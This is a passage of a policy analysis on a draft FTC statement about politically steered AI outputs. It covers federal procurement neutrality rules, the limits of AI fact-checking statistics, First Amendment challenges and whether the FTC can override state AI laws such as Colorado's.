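The Trump administration has already accepted some of these documents from companies that sell AI to the government. Executive Order 14319 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality requirement, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. Like the FTC's draft, the order combines a test of intent with an exception for disclosure.

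The order is more specific about what a company can disclose. It lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documentation. An unintended skew would not break the rule against intentional bias, but a published evaluation might reveal the skew.

On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) describes the aim as reliable outputs free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The guidance directs vendors to measure political bias in their models and disclose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies' requirements must also include documentation and a way for users to give feedback,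 according to GovWhitePapers' summary of the memorandum.

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* reports that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. It also lists exemptions, including one for models that contractors use incidentally in administrative work. Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, a vendor's guide, says that payment depends on compliance and that an agency can terminate the contract of a company that doesn't comply.

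Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny. Self-evaluation is a weakness because the results of companies' political bias tests depend so much on the questions and graders they choose. But a federal agency can at least ask for the test, repeat it and cancel the contract. Someone with a $20 subscription can also cancel, but is unlikely to discover a problem that would justify it.

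Following the purchasing rules also does not protect a company from the FTC. A company could satisfy a federal buyer by handing over its system prompt and evaluations but still fail the draft's test for consumers, who would never see them.

### What users check and what they want

The FTC's figure on unchecked answers comes from a March 2026 *Forbes* column by Ted Ladd, whose headline says that 91 percent of users do not fact-check AI. The column draws on Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, which recorded whether certain behaviours appeared in a sample of anonymized conversations with Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* puts the sample size at almost 10,000.

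Anthropic counted conversations, not people, so the headline is misleading. If every user checked facts in 9 of every 100 conversations, 91 percent of conversations would contain no fact-checking, even though everyone sometimes checked. Some conversations, such as a request for a birthday poem, also contain nothing to check.

The study could not detect checking outside the conversation, so someone who looked up Claude's answer in another browser tab would seem to have accepted it. gu-log's *Do You Actually Know How to Use AI?* (2026), a blog post about the study, adds that the sample covered one week in January 2026 and leaned toward early adopters. For these reasons, the figure is a poor estimate of how many people trust AI answers without checking them.

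Another Anthropic finding may be more useful for designing notices. Fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common when Claude produced something like a document or small app, according to The Decoder, which is a large difference if people visibly check facts in only about 9 percent of conversations. The polished outputs that look most trustworthy may most need a visible notice. A link probably would not be enough, because users clicked on the sources in an AI search summary only 1 percent of the time in Pew research cited by FDD.

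People do say they want more information. The three groups cite *Who Controls the Conversation?*, in which 89 percent of participants supported some level of transparency about system prompts. "Some level" could mean anything from a one-line summary to the full text, and supporting transparency takes less effort than reading a long prompt. The result is a good reason to publish prompts, but it doesn't show that publication would change what ordinary users expect from a chatbot. Journalists and researchers may be the main readers, as they were when a few users found the instruction protecting Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt.

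### Is steering a form of editing?

Critics argue that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model writes. They rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display, and how, as the platform's own expression. Techdirt says what the FTC calls steering is simply editing.

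*Moody* did not settle the matter for AI. Sayyed points to a concurring opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model. That doubt is greatest for an unintended skew, which nobody chose, and smallest when a developer deliberately trains a model to express a political view. The conduct the FTC most wants to stop may therefore have the best claim to constitutional protection.

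The FTC's best reply is that it would be regulating advertising, not a chatbot's answers. Arnold & Porter expects the agency to argue that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. This is a good reply if a company has made a specific false claim. Even if a developer has a right to build a partisan chatbot, it has no right to sell it as one that nobody has tuned politically.

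To test this reply, the three groups imagine an agency announcing that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer. Hardly anyone would accept that as consumer protection. The analogy is persuasive when the supposed promise comes from slogans or the nature of the product, but less so when the promise is specific. If a newspaper advertised that restaurants could not pay for good reviews, and then sold them good reviews, freedom of the press would not protect the advertisement.

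The groups also object to the remedy. A company can normally stop making a false claim, but the groups say the FTC would require an AI company to redesign its model or publish a disclaimer. The ACLU quotes a passage that supports this objection, in which the FTC writes that consumers' expectations come partly from "the inherent value proposition of AI systems as tools to solve human problems". If merely selling a chatbot implies a promise of accuracy, a company can't withdraw the promise by changing its advertisements.

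### What can the government make a company disclose?

The government has some power to require disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial". In *NIFLA* (2018), the Court refused to apply this reasoning to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded abortions.

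A notice giving the rates at which a chatbot refuses to write speeches for and against immigration seems close to *Zauderer*, at least if people accept the test that produced the rates. A notice that the chatbot "puts ideology before accuracy" is closer to *NIFLA*. Many developers would deny that statement, including the developer who corrected a hiring model's faulty records, who would say the change made the model more accurate.

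Sayyed thinks the FTC could avoid the problem by promising not to sue companies that accurately describe their systems' objectives and limits in their own words. That would be sensible, but it would make the standard for notices harder to enforce. Companies naturally choose flattering words, and a developer that suppressed one side's evidence might call this "promoting reliable information". The FTC would have to decide whether the phrase was an honest description or a euphemism, which is again a question about purpose.

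### The charge of one-sidedness

The draft's examples of wrongful steering include "equity", "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology". The three groups argue that the FTC has singled out one side of a political debate as suspect, which the First Amendment forbids even more strictly than other regulation of speech. They add that Executive Order 14319, on which the draft builds, lists ideas such as "critical race theory" and "systemic racism" as objectionable.

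They also point out that the FTC had taken no action against xAI over Grok's political outbursts, although those incidents fit the draft's theory better than its own examples do. This is the stronger criticism. A neutral rule can have one-sided examples, and the agency could easily add Grok to them. A pattern of cases against companies that the president dislikes would be harder to explain, but the FTC has not yet brought any cases on this theory.

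The groups warn that a later commission could use the same power to punish companies for their models' answers on climate change or vaccines. Supporters of the draft would presumably object to that. The danger is smaller if the FTC has to prove that a company broke a specific promise than if it can decide for itself which answers count as ideological.

The draft is still open to constitutional challenge even though it is nonbinding. In *Bantam Books* (1963), which the groups cite, a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. The Supreme Court held that this informal pressure was unconstitutional. The FTC's draft is less direct, because it names no forbidden answers and threatens no particular company.

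### Can the FTC override state law?

The FTC argues that Section 5 overrides any state law that "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" (quoted by Reed Smith). The general principle is hard to dispute, since federal law displaces state law when a company can't obey both, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress intended. But the ACLU finds no support for the claim that Colorado's AI law, or any other state's, requires deception.

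Sayyed replies that a company can obey the state and tell its users that it has done so. If a state did require a developer to equalize a hiring model's selection rates, the developer could make the adjustment and inform the employers who bought the model. It would then comply with state law without deceiving the employers. The disclosure option the FTC itself offers therefore weakens its case for overriding the states.

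Arnold & Porter suggests the agency could respond that laws like Colorado's are an obstacle to Section 5 because they press developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. Sayyed answers that the burden of disclosure can't justify overriding a law. The argument would also be awkward for the FTC, which would be telling courts that adequate disclosure is too difficult while telling companies to rely on it.

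The Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A drug company said it could not obey both federal labelling rules and a state-law duty to warn patients, but the Court found that the company could have strengthened the warning on its label. The Court also gave little weight to the federal drug agency's view that such state laws interfered with its work. An FTC policy statement would probably receive no more deference.

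The three groups give a closer example of an agency relying too heavily on a policy statement. The Federal Communications Commission adopted one on internet freedom in 2005 and later tried to enforce the statement's principles against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. An appeals court threw out the agency's order in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to any duty that Congress had given it. Section 5 clearly forbids deception, so the FTC is better placed to sue a company for that, but the section doesn't mention overriding state AI laws.

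Some critics of the draft share the FTC's concern about state AI laws. R Street Institute (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, says that more than 1,800 AI-related laws are pending, most of them in the states, and that developers can't build a different model for each one. But R Street wants Congress to write the national rules, and opposes using Section 5 to police AI outputs.

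A state law would clearly conflict with the FTC's notice requirement if it required a company to change its model's answers and also forbade the company to tell users. Colorado's new law does nearly the opposite, since it requires developers to tell the businesses that buy their systems about known limitations.
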